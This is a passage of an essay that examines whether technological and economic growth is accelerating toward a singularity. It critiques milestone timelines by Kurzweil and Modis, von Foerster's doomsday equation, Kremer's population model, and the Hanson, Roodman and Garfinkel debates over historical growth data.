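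The economist Tyler Cowen reaches a similar conclusion from a different argument. According to the talk description quoted in *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expects AI to raise growth only from about 2% a year to about 2.5%, because of human bottlenecks. After fifty years, the economy would be 28% larger than without that increase. The growth rate would rise once and then stay steady.

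### Whether the great inventions can be repeated

Robert Gordon, an economist at Northwestern University, argues that the largest gains from technology are behind us. In *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016), he describes the century from 1870 to 1970 as unique in American history. Electricity, the internal combustion engine, running water, modern medicine and the telephone changed nearly every part of daily life at about the same time. Many of those changes could happen only once. Travel went from the speed of a horse to the speed of a jet, and airliners have not got faster since about 1958. Homes that had been cold in winter and hot in summer became comfortable all year, which left little room for further improvement in their temperature.

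Gordon thinks inventions since 1970 have mattered less than earlier ones because they mostly affected entertainment, communication and information. In an earlier paper, he asked readers whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets. He expected most people to keep the water and toilets. In his book, he predicts gradual gains from AI, robots and driverless cars. He forecast that American output per person would grow by only 0.8% a year from 2015 to 2040, partly because of an ageing population, inequality and other problems that have little to do with invention.

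Gordon's examples show that those particular gains are used up, but others of the same size may remain. In 1870 someone could have made the same argument about railways, which had already replaced the horse for long journeys, without foreseeing the aeroplane. A cure for most cancers, or a drug that slowed ageing, would also be a huge improvement that could happen only once. Whether such things are within reach depends on biology and on how much AI speeds up research, and Gordon's history provides little evidence about either.

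### Demand as a limit on growth

The Cambridge economist Diane Coyle points out that nearly all economic studies of AI look at how much more it could help people produce (*Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'*, Bennett School of Public Policy, 3 December 2026). Growth also depends on what people want the extra production for. An invention creates value by solving a problem people care about, and once that problem is solved, further growth has to come from solving others.

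Artificial light is her clearest example. Between the mid-nineteenth and late twentieth centuries, the labour needed to pay for an hour of good reading light fell from three hours to less than half a second. That is an improvement of more than 20,000 times, but people didn't buy enough extra light to keep spending on it high. Electricity generation is now about 2% of British GDP, and printing 0.5%. The modern economy could not exist without electricity and printing, but they no longer drive its growth.

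Once any technology gets cheap enough, further improvements of the same size add far less to growth. Suppose people spend 20% of their income on services that AI can provide. If AI cuts the price by 90%, they can buy the same services and save 18% of their income. If they instead buy twice as much, the services take 4% of their income, and a second price cut of 90% would save them only 3.6%. In terms of Acemoglu's formula, the share of the economy that AI affects shrinks as AI gets cheaper.

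Coyle expects spending to shift towards whatever stays scarce, which she guesses will be human relationships, trust and work done by hand. Demand would then be a different kind of limit from the one Narayanan describes. An AI could become good enough to do a nurse's job, but that would not help much if patients were paying for the company of a human.

The strength of this limit depends on how much people value what AI cannot supply. If AI and robots could provide nearly everything people want, including things nobody has thought of yet, only a small part of the economy would be left to hold growth back. Coyle herself calls AI's potential for discovery "clearly immense". A technology can also be important while making up a small share of GDP, as electricity is. Her argument therefore counts against explosive growth much more than against Vinge's turning point. For example, an AI that took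 over most military planning could change who holds power on Earth while adding little to what people consume.

### What the advances of 2026 change

The claims about what AI cannot do have held up worst. In July 2026 Narayanan said that language models seemed "nowhere close" to making the surprising connections between distant fields that people associate with great scientific discoveries. Four months later AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859 (The Economist, *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*, 2026). This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that AI lags far behind human creativity, at least in mathematics.

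Narayanan had also said that AI is much better at tasks whose results are easy to check, and proofs are among the easiest results to check. AI may still do worse when results are harder to check. His team gives AI agents a machine learning research problem and a budget of a few thousand dollars. The problem comes from a paper that human researchers have written but not yet made public, so the agents cannot look up the answer and those researchers can judge their work. Kapoor and colleagues reported in November that expert reviewers had unambiguously rejected the agents' papers. However, the project was under way by July, so the agents may well have been weaker than the systems that produced the autumn's proofs.

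The argument about slow adoption has weakened much less. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that new breakthroughs should not cast doubt on their view, because they predict slow effects even when capabilities advance rapidly. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis does not shorten clinical trials or change hospital procedures. It also does not affect Coyle's argument, since almost no one wanted to buy such a proof. Progress in AI does make Acemoglu's 0.66% less credible as a maximum, because better models can do more tasks and save more on each one. But the share of tasks that firms find worth automating will still depend partly on how quickly they reorganise.

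### Whether AI could do the adapting

People who expect faster change reply that if adaptation is slow because people do it, AI could do the adapting too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, the pseudonymous blogger theahura (2026) argues that nobody has explained why AI could not learn any given thing a person can do, "including manage other AIs". For example, developers could pay people to record themselves at work and train the next model on the recordings. Much of the work of adapting to AI consists of tasks of this sort, such as connecting software to old databases, redesigning workflows, training staff and writing applications to regulators.

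New firms might not need to adapt, just as an electric factory built from scratch had no steam-era floor plan to rearrange. A company designed around AI from the start could take customers from older firms without waiting for those firms to change. This is probably the biggest weakness in using electricity as a precedent, since electricity could not redesign the factories it powered, as AI might.

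The reply works less well where something other than a shortage of skilled work causes the delay. A five-year clinical trial takes five years no matter who designs it, unless regulators accept other evidence. Kapoor and colleagues would like regulators to do so, and ask whether simulation could replace some testing. Voters, judges and professional bodies also have to agree to many changes. AI could draft a new law in seconds, but the legislature would still have to pass it.

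Narayanan thinks society should not allow AI to run companies and hire and fire people. He thinks this would be a disaster for human dignity and democratic government even if the AI behaved as its designers intended. His forecast that people will stay in control is therefore partly a proposal, and he says achieving it will take hard political work. Vinge thought such restraint would fail. Fisher and Severini point out that Vinge's 1993 paper added competition to the forces driving the singularity, because the advantages of superintelligent machines would be too great for people to hold back. If one firm let AI run its operations and undercut its rivals, the rivals would have to copy it or persuade the government to stop it, and the government would be watching what other countries allowed.

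## Whether lists of historical milestones show acceleration

Most people first encounter the claim that technological change is accelerating through a timeline of great inventions. *Technology over the long run* (2023), by the economist Max Roser at Our World in Data, presents a popular example. It begins with the first stone tools, 3.4 million years ago. Our ancestors controlled fire 2.4 million years later. Agriculture, writing and the wheel came several thousand years apart, but people went from the Wright brothers' first flight to the Moon in 66 years. Roser drew the distant past as a spiral, with 200,000 years to each turn, and stretched out the years since 1800. On an evenly spaced timeline, nearly all the inventions would crowd together at the right-hand end.

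The crowding could mean that inventions really came faster, or that the people who make timelines include more recent events than old ones.

### How to read Kurzweil's chart

*The Singularity Is Near* (Kurzweil, 2005) graphs the timeline with one point for each milestone. The horizontal axis shows how many years ago the event happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both scales are logarithmic, so each step along an axis multiplies the number of years by ten. This lets the origin of life and the personal computer fit on the same graph.

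In Kurzweil's list of milestones, the gap between each event and the next is roughly half the earlier event's age. Life began roughly 4 billion years ago, and he put the next milestone, complex cells, 2 billion years later. The personal computer was about 30 years old when he wrote, and the World Wide Web had followed it after 14 years. When the gaps are plotted against the events' ages, the points therefore form a roughly straight line that slopes down towards the present.

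Kurzweil saw this line as evidence for his law of accelerating returns, and wrote that it "does not depend on my particular selection of events". To show this, he plotted fifteen lists together, from sources including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, the American Museum of Natural History and the astronomer Carl Sagan. The points were more scattered but still followed the line.

### How a list can create the line

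Someone compiling a list of milestones can produce the same line even if milestones never became more frequent. Suppose something notable happened every decade for the last 8,000 years, but the list includes only one event for each doubling of age. The table shows the result for lists compiled in 1500 and 2000.

| Age of event (years) | Gap to next event (years) | Date in the 1500 list | Date in the 2000 list |
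|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 4,000 | 6500 BC | 6000 BC |
| 4,000 | 2,000 | 2500 BC | 2000 BC |
| 2,000 | 1,000 | 500 BC | about AD 1 |
| 1,000 | 500 | AD 500 | AD 1000 |
| 500 | 250 | AD 1000 | AD 1500 |
| 250 | 125 | AD 1250 | AD 1750 |

Both lists give exactly the same straight line. If we continue the pattern, the gaps between milestones shrink to nothing at the date the list was compiled. The singularity, in the mathematical sense, therefore falls in 1500 for the first list and in 2000 for the second.

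Roser's two most striking gaps come close to this pattern, although one is about 36,000 times as long as the other. The longer gap, from stone tools to fire, is 71% of the age of stone tools, and the shorter one, from the first flight to the Moon landing, was 55% of the age of powered flight when Roser wrote.

In *New Millennium AI and the Convergence of History*, the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber found that the intervals between the most notable events of the last 40,000 years seemed to converge to zero within a few decades. He then asked whether this was only a by-product of how people allocate memory to the past. *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI* (2007) suggests a general rule that societies give equal space in their histories to periods that get exponentially longer the further back they are. This would explain why every age has had prophets who thought the end was near.

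Kurzweil's chart stopped about thirty years before his book came out. The blogger Kevin Drum extended the line to the present in Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005) and found that major inventions should already have been arriving about a week apart. The technology writer Kevin Kelly added in The Technium's *The Singularity Is Always Near* that if Benjamin Franklin had drawn the same graph in 1800, it would have shown the singularity happening in 1800.

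Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, called Drum's extension "utterly invalid" because nobody can extend a line when the time axis is logarithmic. He said the charts show only past acceleration, and that forecasts need a chart with an ordinary time axis. This is a large concession, because it means the milestone chart cannot support his date of 2045. He also doesn't answer the objection about selection, which applies to the past as much as to the future.

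Kelly's Franklin example needs one qualification. If the gaps between real events were shrinking towards a fixed date such as 2045, and Franklin had recorded those events without bias, his line would have bent. The singularity was still 245 years away, so the most recent gaps would have been too long to fit a straight line. Comparing lists from different centuries could therefore separate real acceleration from the effect of memory, but the fifteen lists can't do this because the people who made them were all looking back from roughly the same date.

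### The man who collected the data

Much of Kurzweil's evidence came from Theodore Modis, a physicist and forecaster who thinks Kurzweil misread it. In *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis (2002) gathered 302 dates from thirteen lists and reduced them to 28 milestones, from the Big Bang to the Internet. He sorted the dates into bins that got wider further back in time, choosing the widths so that each bin held one cluster of events, and counted each cluster as one milestone.

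Modis said the clusters were visible in the data and that his choice of bins was not arbitrary. But he put one milestone in each bin and used bins that widen steadily into the past, which is almost exactly the rule that produced the table above. The milestones in *The Rise and Possible Decline of Societal Complexity* (Modis, 2026) have the same spacing. From the control of fire to nuclear energy and the transistor, each milestone is between 1.8 and 4 times as old as the next, with ages measured back from 2000.

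Sagan compressed the history of the universe into a single calendar year, in which one second represents about 475 years. His entries for the last 5,000 years come roughly every 500 years, with no sign of acceleration. As Modis pointed out, Sagan seems to have listed what happened in each second of the calendar, which would space the entries evenly. Both compilers' methods strongly influenced the gaps they found.

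To get from dates to a rate of change, Modis assumed that all his milestones were equally important, and defined importance as the complexity an event added multiplied by the time until the next one. This gives

added complexity = constant ÷ gap to the next milestone

Complexity here is just the reciprocal of the gap between milestones, and nobody measured it separately. The assumption of equal importance can also make steady growth look like acceleration. If a quantity starts at 100 units and doubles every 100 years, and a historian records a milestone each time it gains another 100 units, the first milestone comes after 100 years, the second about 58 years later, and the third about 42 years after that.

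Modis fitted an exponential curve and an S-curve to his data. In the exponential, each gap between milestones is about half the one before, so the milestones converge on a mathematical singularity. In the S-curve, the rate of change peaks and then falls. The S-curve fitted slightly better, and Modis preferred it partly because the exponential implied the absurd result that all future milestones would arrive within 26 years.

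The two curves predicted different dates for milestones, so Modis could test them. Modis (2024) reports in *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity* that the exponential predicted major milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, and that none appeared. The S-curve put the next two in 2033 and 2078. In *Complexity in the Wake of Artificial Intelligence*, Modis (2025) then counted the arrival of AI in 2023 as the next milestone, ten years earlier than the S-curve had predicted, and moved the following one from 2078 to about 2050.

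The failed predictions are evidence against extending the exponential literally. They are weaker evidence that change is slowing, because Modis decided what counted as a milestone. Someone who counted the smartphone and social media as separate milestones would get a different score. The supposed peak also moves later as time passes. Modis put it around 1990 in 2002, but his 2025 fit put it between the Internet and AI, which he dates to 1995 and 2023. An S-curve fitted to a list with fewer milestones further back in time can have the same bias as Kurzweil's line.

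Technology does not have to follow an S-curve. Fisher and Severini cite Modis's 2005 forecast that Internet use would level off at about 72%. It has since reached about 92% in the United States. Modis himself wrote in *The Singularity Myth* (2006) that the milestone fits were too uncertain to take seriously.

### A formula with a date in this century

The Russian physicist Alexander Panov compiled another series of milestones, which he called phase transitions. Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run patterns in history, analysed it alongside the Kurzweil–Modis series in *The 21st Century Singularity and its Big History Implications*. Following Panov, he looked at the number of transitions per year, which is one divided by the gap. A simple hyperbolic formula for this is

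transitions per year = C ÷ (T − t)

where t is the current date, T is the date of the mathematical singularity and C is a constant. If C is 2, transitions come every 500 years when T is a thousand years away, and every 50 years when it is a century away. The fit finds the values of C and T that best match the list.

The fitted date falls in the first half of this century. Panov and Korotayev read it as a turning point after which the pace of change will begin to fall, not as a moment of infinitely fast progress. Their reading is more sensible than the literal one, but the formula describes only the approach to T, so the slowdown needs separate evidence.

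Estimating T from the data improves on Kurzweil's chart, because T could in principle be far from the present. But the worked example would also fit this formula perfectly, with T equal to the year of compilation. We would therefore expect a date within a few decades of the lists from either recency bias or real acceleration, and we cannot tell which is responsible from the fit alone.

Whether a list of milestones shows acceleration also depends on its subject. Korotayev (2024), in *Complexity growth patterns in the Big History*, found that cosmic development slowed for a few billion years after the Big Bang, which is hard to reconcile with a single law of acceleration across the whole history of the universe.

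### How well the defenders' replies hold up

Kurzweil's main defence is that independent lists agree. Modis says the fifteen lists were much less independent than they looked. He supplied the dates for the biochemist Paul Boyer's list and wrote another himself, and twelve others strongly influenced both. The fifteenth was an average of thirteen of the others. Many of the lists also have little or nothing on modern technology. In Modis's data, the *Britannica* list has no event after the appearance of modern humans 100,000 years ago, and the museum's list ends with Columbus. Only Sagan's list and Modis's own cover the twentieth century.

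Even fully independent compilers could share a bias, since they all know more about recent centuries than about the Stone Age. Older predictions would be a better check. In 1909, Henry Adams worked out phases of history that would reach their limit in 1921. Although he used a formula rather than a list of milestones, his date was also suspiciously close to when he was writing.

The other defence is that forgetting cannot explain the whole pattern. In 2012 Modis wrote that the fading of old events from memory "would suffice to explain the exponential pattern", and asked whether people a thousand years from now would know what the Internet was. But he now argues that the greatest milestones are unlikely to be forgotten. He adds that his results depend mostly on the six most recent milestones, from the Renaissance onwards, and that this period is too short and well documented for historians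 to have missed anything that important.

This is a good reply to the worry about forgetting, but it doesn't solve the problem of grouping. From the Renaissance to AI, the gaps between milestones in Modis's latest list are 287, 103, 46, 46 and 28 years. Electricity, the telephone, radio, the car and the aeroplane all belong to one milestone dated to about 1900, which combines 19 entries in the 2025 version. If he had counted those inventions separately, the years around 1900 could look at least as crowded as any period since. Because the five gaps depend so heavily on what he grouped together, they cannot establish whether progress has sped up over the last century.

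### What milestones can show

Some of the speed-up is too large for gaps in our memory of the past to explain. We can avoid the problem with Kurzweil's chart by asking how often a major change in technology fell within a fixed period, such as an 80-year lifetime. The 2.4 million years between stone tools and fire contain 30,000 such lifetimes. Archaeologists have surely missed inventions from that time, especially those made of wood, skin or fibre, which rot. But even if they had missed a thousand major ones, only about one lifetime in thirty would have included one.

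Many people who were alive for the Wright brothers' first flight lived to see the Moon landing. According to Our World in Data, for most of the past the technologies people knew as children were still central to their lives in old age, whereas recent generations have commonly seen things they could not have imagined in childhood become ordinary. That difference remains whether the list of milestones was compiled in 1950 or 2026, and it doesn't require all milestones to be equally important. But it compares modern life with a very distant past, so it cannot settle whether a child born in 1950 has seen more change than one born in 1880.

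## Whether population and output have grown ever faster

Lists of milestones depend on which events their compilers thought important. Population and economic output are better tests of acceleration, because someone could in principle have measured them. Estimates of both cover thousands of years. Since 1960, several researchers have fitted curves to these estimates, and some reach infinity this century.

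### The doomsday formula

In *Doomsday*, published in *Science*, von Foerster, Mora and Amiot (1960) gave a date for the end of the world. They suggested that a larger human population might live better and grow faster, because people can communicate and work together against nature. This would make people an exception to biologists' usual assumption that crowding slows a population's growth, as it does for fruit flies in a milk bottle.

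They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and got

N = 1.79 × 10^11 / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the number of people and t is the year. The estimates typically differed from the curve by about 7%. With an exponent this close to 1, the population doubles each time the remaining time halves. In the general growth equation dA/dt = kA^r, this is the case where r is about 2. The formula reaches infinity, a mathematical singularity, when t is 2026.87, in mid-November 2026.

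| Date | Formula (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.5 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2020 | 27 | 7.9 |
| October 2026 | about 2,000 | 8.3 |

For thirty years the formula's predictions were slightly too low. They matched the real population in the early 1990s and then rose far above it. According to Shendruk (2026), in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*, the formula implied that the population would be doubling every five years by 2016 and every six months by the end of 2025. A month before the predicted date, the real population was about 8.3 billion, as DeGeurin (2026) reported in *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026*, and people in dozens of countries worried that too few babies were being born.

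The exact day was a joke. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told *Newsweek* that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday (Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*). The paper gave a margin of 5.5 years either way, so the range runs until 2032. But even with the date moved to the end of that range and its other numbers unchanged, the formula would still give far too many people for November 2026, about 33 billion.

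Von Foerster and colleagues did not expect an infinite population. Their subtitle makes the date conditional on growth continuing as it had for two thousand years, and they wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population constant. In 1960 that meant halving the birth rate, to a little over two children per family. Luis Rocha, who discussed the paper with von Foerster, remembers it as tongue-in-cheek. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, says von Foerster wanted people to curb population growth before the planet's limits did. The historian Alan MacEachern, who has read through von Foerster's papers, is less certain what he wanted. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, never dropped the deadpan manner in public, and never wrote about human population again.

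Kevin Kelly argued that a milestone chart would have shown the singularity arriving in whatever year someone drew it. The population curve can be tested for this problem in a way that milestone charts cannot. Von Foerster and colleagues calculated that if Charlemagne had known their formula and the population figures up to his own time, he could have predicted the date to within 300 years. Elizabeth I could have done so to within 110 years, and Napoleon to within 30. If the acceleration were only an effect of paying more attention to recent events, Charlemagne's predicted date should have fallen around AD 800. The population curve therefore passes the test, but the result depends on the accuracy of modern estimates of the population in Charlemagne's time.

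### More people, more ideas

Von Foerster explained only vaguely why a larger population would grow faster. Thirty-three years later, the economist Michael Kremer gave a more precise explanation in *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) by combining two old ideas.

The first is that an invention costs the same to make however many people use it. If each person is equally likely to invent something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use all of them. So

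growth rate of technology = g × population

where g is how productive each person is at inventing. The second idea comes from Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued that population expands until people have only just enough to live on. Better farming then leads to more people, who are no richer than before. Land limits how many, because each extra person leaves less of it for everyone else. If land accounts for a third of the value of output, a 1% improvement in technology will support about 3% more people. So

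growth rate of population = growth rate of technology ÷ land's share of output

Together, the two imply that the growth rate of population is proportional to its size, so doubling the population doubles its growth rate. This gives a reason for von Foerster's hyperbola. Karnofsky's argument about AI relies on the same feedback loop.

Kremer compared this prediction with population estimates going back a million years. These are some of them:

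| Year | Population (millions) | Growth per year over the following period |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BC | 0.125 | 0.0003% |
| 10,000 BC | 4 | 0.0045% |
| 4000 BC | 7 | 0.069% |
| AD 1 | 170 | 0.056% |
| 1000 | 265 | 0.19% |
| 1300 | 360 | −0.03% |
| 1700 | 610 | 0.33% |
| 1900 | 1,625 | 0.83% |
| 1960 | 3,019 | 2.0% |
| 1980 | 4,450 | 1.8% |

From the table's first row to 1960, population rose about 24,000-fold and its growth rate about 6,800-fold. The two are close enough to proportional over this range to make constant exponential growth very hard to defend. The pattern is much weaker in the middle of the table. Between 4000 BC and AD 1, population grew 24-fold while its growth rate fell slightly.

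Kremer also tested the idea without growth rates, by comparing populations that the sea cut off from each other when the last ice age ended about 12,000 years ago. They could no longer share inventions, so if more people have more ideas, the largest population should have advanced furthest by the time Columbus reconnected them. In 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, with the cities and calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Next came mainland Australia, where people hunted and gathered, and then Tasmania, which lacked even the mainland's boomerangs and bone needles (Athenarium's *The population-technology dynamic* quotes Kremer's comparison). The fifth region was tiny Flinders Island, between Tasmania and the mainland. *More people, more ideas*, a summary of Kremer's paper, reports that population density followed the same order as land area, as we would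 expect if larger populations had found ways to feed more people per square mile.

Five regions would fall into the predicted order by luck only once in 120 times. However, a large continent has advantages besides its number of inventors, such as more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate. The comparison is good evidence that isolated small groups fall behind, but it doesn't show that progress is proportional to population.

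It also doesn't apply to individual modern countries, as Kremer pointed out. Belgium has fewer people than Zaire (now the Democratic Republic of the Congo) but is richer, because it has the skills and institutions to use inventions from everywhere. The relevant population is everyone who shares ideas, which today is nearly the whole world.

### How the loop broke

World population growth peaked at about 2% a year in the 1960s, just after von Foerster's paper appeared. According to *News just in* (Hart, 2026), the population took 121 years to double from 1 billion to 2 billion, which it reached in 1926. The next two doublings took 48 years each, the second ending in 2022. By then growth had been slowing for decades, and the best current estimates have the population peaking at 10.3 billion towards the end of this century.

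Kremer's explanation is that population takes time to respond to better technology. While progress was slow, population kept up with it and people stayed poor. Once progress was fast enough, incomes rose before population could catch up, and richer people eventually chose to have fewer children. Women had five children on average in 1960 and have 2.2 now. Von Foerster and colleagues had called for the birth rate to halve, and it did so without a government-run "peoplo-stat" to control population.

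One of von Foerster's correspondents saw this possibility at once. In November 1960, a housewife from Wolfville, Nova Scotia, who was pregnant again in middle age, wrote to him after reading about the paper in *Time*. In the letter, which MacEachern found in the archive, she said the population problem would soon be solved if women could have only the children they wanted. Her forecast turned out to be better than that of von Foerster's equation, which did not account for such choices. He wrote back that he agreed with everything she said.

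More output no longer produces more people, but that is the only link in the loop that has broken. Alexander (2019), in *1960*, drew on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano to suggest that AI could replace this link, and Karnofsky later suggested the same. A country that gets richer today cannot easily turn the extra money into more researchers, because people take decades to raise and educate, but it could quickly buy computers to run AI researchers.

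The loop would explain the long acceleration, and its breaking would explain why the acceleration ended, which counts in the theory's favour. But the old loop depended on people, who can do every job an economy needs. An AI that did most of a researcher's work but needed a human for the rest would only partly restore the loop, and estimating how much growth would follow requires economic models of automation.

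### Three steady modes

A smooth curve is not the only way to describe a growth rate that has risen over time. The economist Robin Hanson proposed that history consists of a few long periods, each with its own steady growth rate. Hanson (1998), in *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, fitted three such growth modes to two million years of world output:

| Growth mode | Doubling time | Compared with the previous mode |
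|---|---|---|
| Hunting | about 224,000 years | |
| Farming | about 909 years | about 250 times faster |
| Industry | about 6.3 years | about 145 times faster |

The modes overlap, because a new one begins in a small part of the economy and takes time to dominate. Hanson found that the industrial revolution was smoother than the shift to farming, because industry worked alongside farming, whereas farming replaced hunting. The overlap also makes the last figure look too fast, since it measures the growth of industry alone. Hanson's *Long-Run Growth Trends* (1998) estimates that the world economy as a whole was doubling about every 15 years.

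Hanson then asked what would happen if another mode arrived and the pattern held. If the doubling time fell from 6.3 years by the same factors as before, the economy would double every 9 to 16 days. An economy that doubled every two weeks would grow about 67-million-fold in a year. Starting from 15 years instead gives a doubling time of three to five and a half weeks. An early version of the work, from June 1998, gave a much wider range of one month to four years.

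Such different answers are to be expected, because history contains only two changes of mode to extrapolate from. In his abstract, Hanson claims only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century. The method also doesn't explain why a new mode should appear at all. Its strength is that its conclusion doesn't depend much on the details. Even in Hanson's "slow" case, the economy doubles every two years. That is growth of 41% a year, which counts as explosive, and twenty doublings would take only forty years.

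### Roodman's model of world output

The most careful smooth curve is by the economist David Roodman. Open Philanthropy published it in 2020 as *Modeling the Human Trajectory*. The core of the model is an equation for gross world product, Y:

growth rate of Y = s × Y^B

Here s is a constant. This is the general growth equation again, with B = r − 1, so growth is exponential if B = 0 and hyperbolic if B > 0. Kremer's theory corresponds to B = 1.

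Roodman's main contribution was to add chance. Good and bad luck both accumulate in a real economy. A plague, for example, leaves fewer people and less output for later growth to build on. Earlier researchers drew a smooth curve and treated each estimate's distance from it as a separate error. Roodman instead let random shocks affect growth at every moment and carry forward. His model gives a range of possible histories and their probabilities, so he could check whether the actual history was a likely one.

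When the model is fitted to estimates of gross world product since 10,000 BC, B is about 0.55, which means that each doubling takes, on average, about 68% as long as the one before. When run forward from the present, the model gives a median date of 2047 for gross world product to become infinite.

The fit has two weak spots. When Roodman used only the data up to 1700, the model gave about a one in ten chance of output being as high as it was in 1820, so the industrial revolution came on more suddenly than the curve implies. Growth over the last half-century has also been slower than the curve implies. Without random shocks, an economy with a B of 0.55 whose output will reach infinity in 2047 should have been growing at about 6.5% a year in 2019, but the actual rate was about 3%.

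Roodman acknowledged the slowdown, but pointed out that earlier ones had ended in bursts of innovation such as the European Enlightenment. He thought that this time might be different and that nobody could be sure. His curve can't settle the question, and its median date is hard to take literally because it depends on growth jumping back to a path that it has already left. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth?* describes growth as roughly constant since 1900, after rising over the long run. Extrapolating from the last century alone therefore gives a very different answer from extrapolating from the last 10,000 years.

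### How much anyone knows about early growth

All of these curves rely on estimates for periods when nobody was counting, and the estimates for output are even less reliable than those for population. Hanson took his series from the economist Brad De Long, who had joined modern figures for world output to population figures for much earlier periods. For most of history, the output curves are therefore largely derived from population, so the two are not independent evidence for acceleration.

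In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020), Ben Garfinkel, then a researcher at Oxford, reported that Kremer's figures for 10,000 BC to 400 BC seem to derive from a single speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Even the modern figures have been less reliable than they look. As late as the 1970s, estimates of China's population differed by up to 15%.

Whether population growth appears to accelerate in Kremer's table can depend on a single estimate. Population grew from 4 million in 10,000 BC to 170 million in AD 1, or about 0.037% a year. It then grew to 425 million by 1500, or about 0.061% a year, so growth seems to have sped up. But it is entirely possible that the true population in AD 1 was 50% higher, at 255 million. In that case, growth slowed slightly, from 0.042% a year before that date to 0.034% after it.

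Garfinkel also fitted a curve like Roodman's to population before 1700. The exponent, which is 0 for exponential growth, came out between about −0.2 and 0.5. He looked at newer estimates too, in which archaeologists infer population from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains at different times. These showed bursts of growth in particular regions, which he thought were weak evidence against a steady acceleration. He thought there was about a one in three chance that these data are useless for the question.

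He concluded that growth certainly sped up around the industrial revolution, but that there is almost no evidence that this was part of an older trend. A few separate jumps would explain the data at least as well as one smooth curve. He found jumps plausible because foraging, farming and industrial societies seem to have grown for different reasons. Farmers could accumulate more property than foragers who kept moving, and they also grew by clearing land and spreading better crops, which doesn't require many new inventions.

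Kremer's theory also has a weakness, because it assumes that ideas don't get harder to find. Garfinkel noted that the model may no longer predict hyperbolic growth if we estimate one of its key numbers from modern data. The values that MacAskill and Moorhouse used for modern research illustrate this. If land's share of output is a third, the growth rate of population in Kremer's model varies with population to the power 0.75 − 2.4/3, which is about zero. Population then grows exponentially, at a steady rate. If land's share is a tenth, the power is about 0.5 and the growth rate rises with population. Kremer considered both shares, and one-third was his generous estimate.

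Roodman replied that Garfinkel's main test was too strict. Garfinkel mostly tested whether growth rises in exact proportion to the size of the economy (a B of 1), but growth accelerates towards infinity with any B above 0, and most of Garfinkel's range for the years before 1700 is above 0. Roodman also wanted a rival model that stated its assumptions about chance, because almost any curve can fit the data if any mismatch can be counted as error. But he accepted that growth may well have accelerated in episodes, and thought it quite possible that all the episodes are in the past.

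Christiano made a different objection in the discussion under Garfinkel's essay. He agreed that the figures for AD 1 to 1500 are too unreliable to show much. But without them, he argued, we should fall back on what seemed likely before, and one continuous process with a lot of luck is a simpler explanation than three separate modes. He also argued that the three modes fit badly after 1500, when the data are best, because growth rose over several centuries instead of switching from one rate to another. Garfinkel answered that a transition spread across many countries would look messy anyway, and that part of the rise after 1500 may have been a fluke, since American crops such as potatoes and maize had just reached the rest of the world.

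Karnofsky had relied on Roodman's curve, and in *A note on historical economic growth*, published on his blog Cold Takes, he still thought the data were a reasonable, though ambiguous, fit with acceleration. Even if history consists of separate modes, the industrial one is far faster and shorter than the two before it, which raises the question of whether there will be another. Hanson's extrapolation from separate modes is at least as dramatic as Roodman's from a smooth curve. Karnofsky's case for explosive growth rests mainly on what AI could do, so he thought it would still stand, with somewhat less support, if Garfinkel were right.

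The choice between the two pictures still matters for forecasting. A smooth curve would give us some basis for predicting when the next acceleration is due, but if growth comes in jumps, we couldn't infer from two past jumps when a third will happen or whether it will happen at all. Christiano similarly concluded "maybe, maybe not" from the record, which was enough for him to stop assuming that the future would resemble the recent past and to look instead at what the technology was doing.

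### What changed in the industrial revolution

The dispute depends largely on the industrial revolution, the only acceleration with good records. If it continued an older trend, it supports Roodman. AI Impacts' *Was the industrial revolution a drastic departure from historic trends?* (2020) graphed doubling times against gross world product and found the revolution almost perfectly on trend, but called the analysis "very crude" and took no position. If instead a specific change in Britain removed an old limit on growth, the revolution looks more like one of Garfinkel's jumps.

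In 2025, the economists Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson estimated English productivity over several centuries and found evidence that it was not growing before 1600. Until then, wages rose only when population fell, as after a plague, which is what Malthus would predict for an economy without productivity growth. Productivity rose considerably from 1600 to 1800. Growth took off around 1800, and wages rose more in sixty years than in the previous two hundred.

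The price of land is a clue to what changed. A farming economy needs land for almost everything, including food for workers, fodder for horses and wood for fuel. Rents stayed almost flat from 1750 onwards, even though growth in population and capital should have made land scarcer and rents much higher. The economy must therefore have come to depend much less on land. The most likely reason is coal, which provides a great deal of energy from very little land, and steam engines could turn that energy into mechanical work. European cities near coalfields also grew faster than others, but only after 1750.

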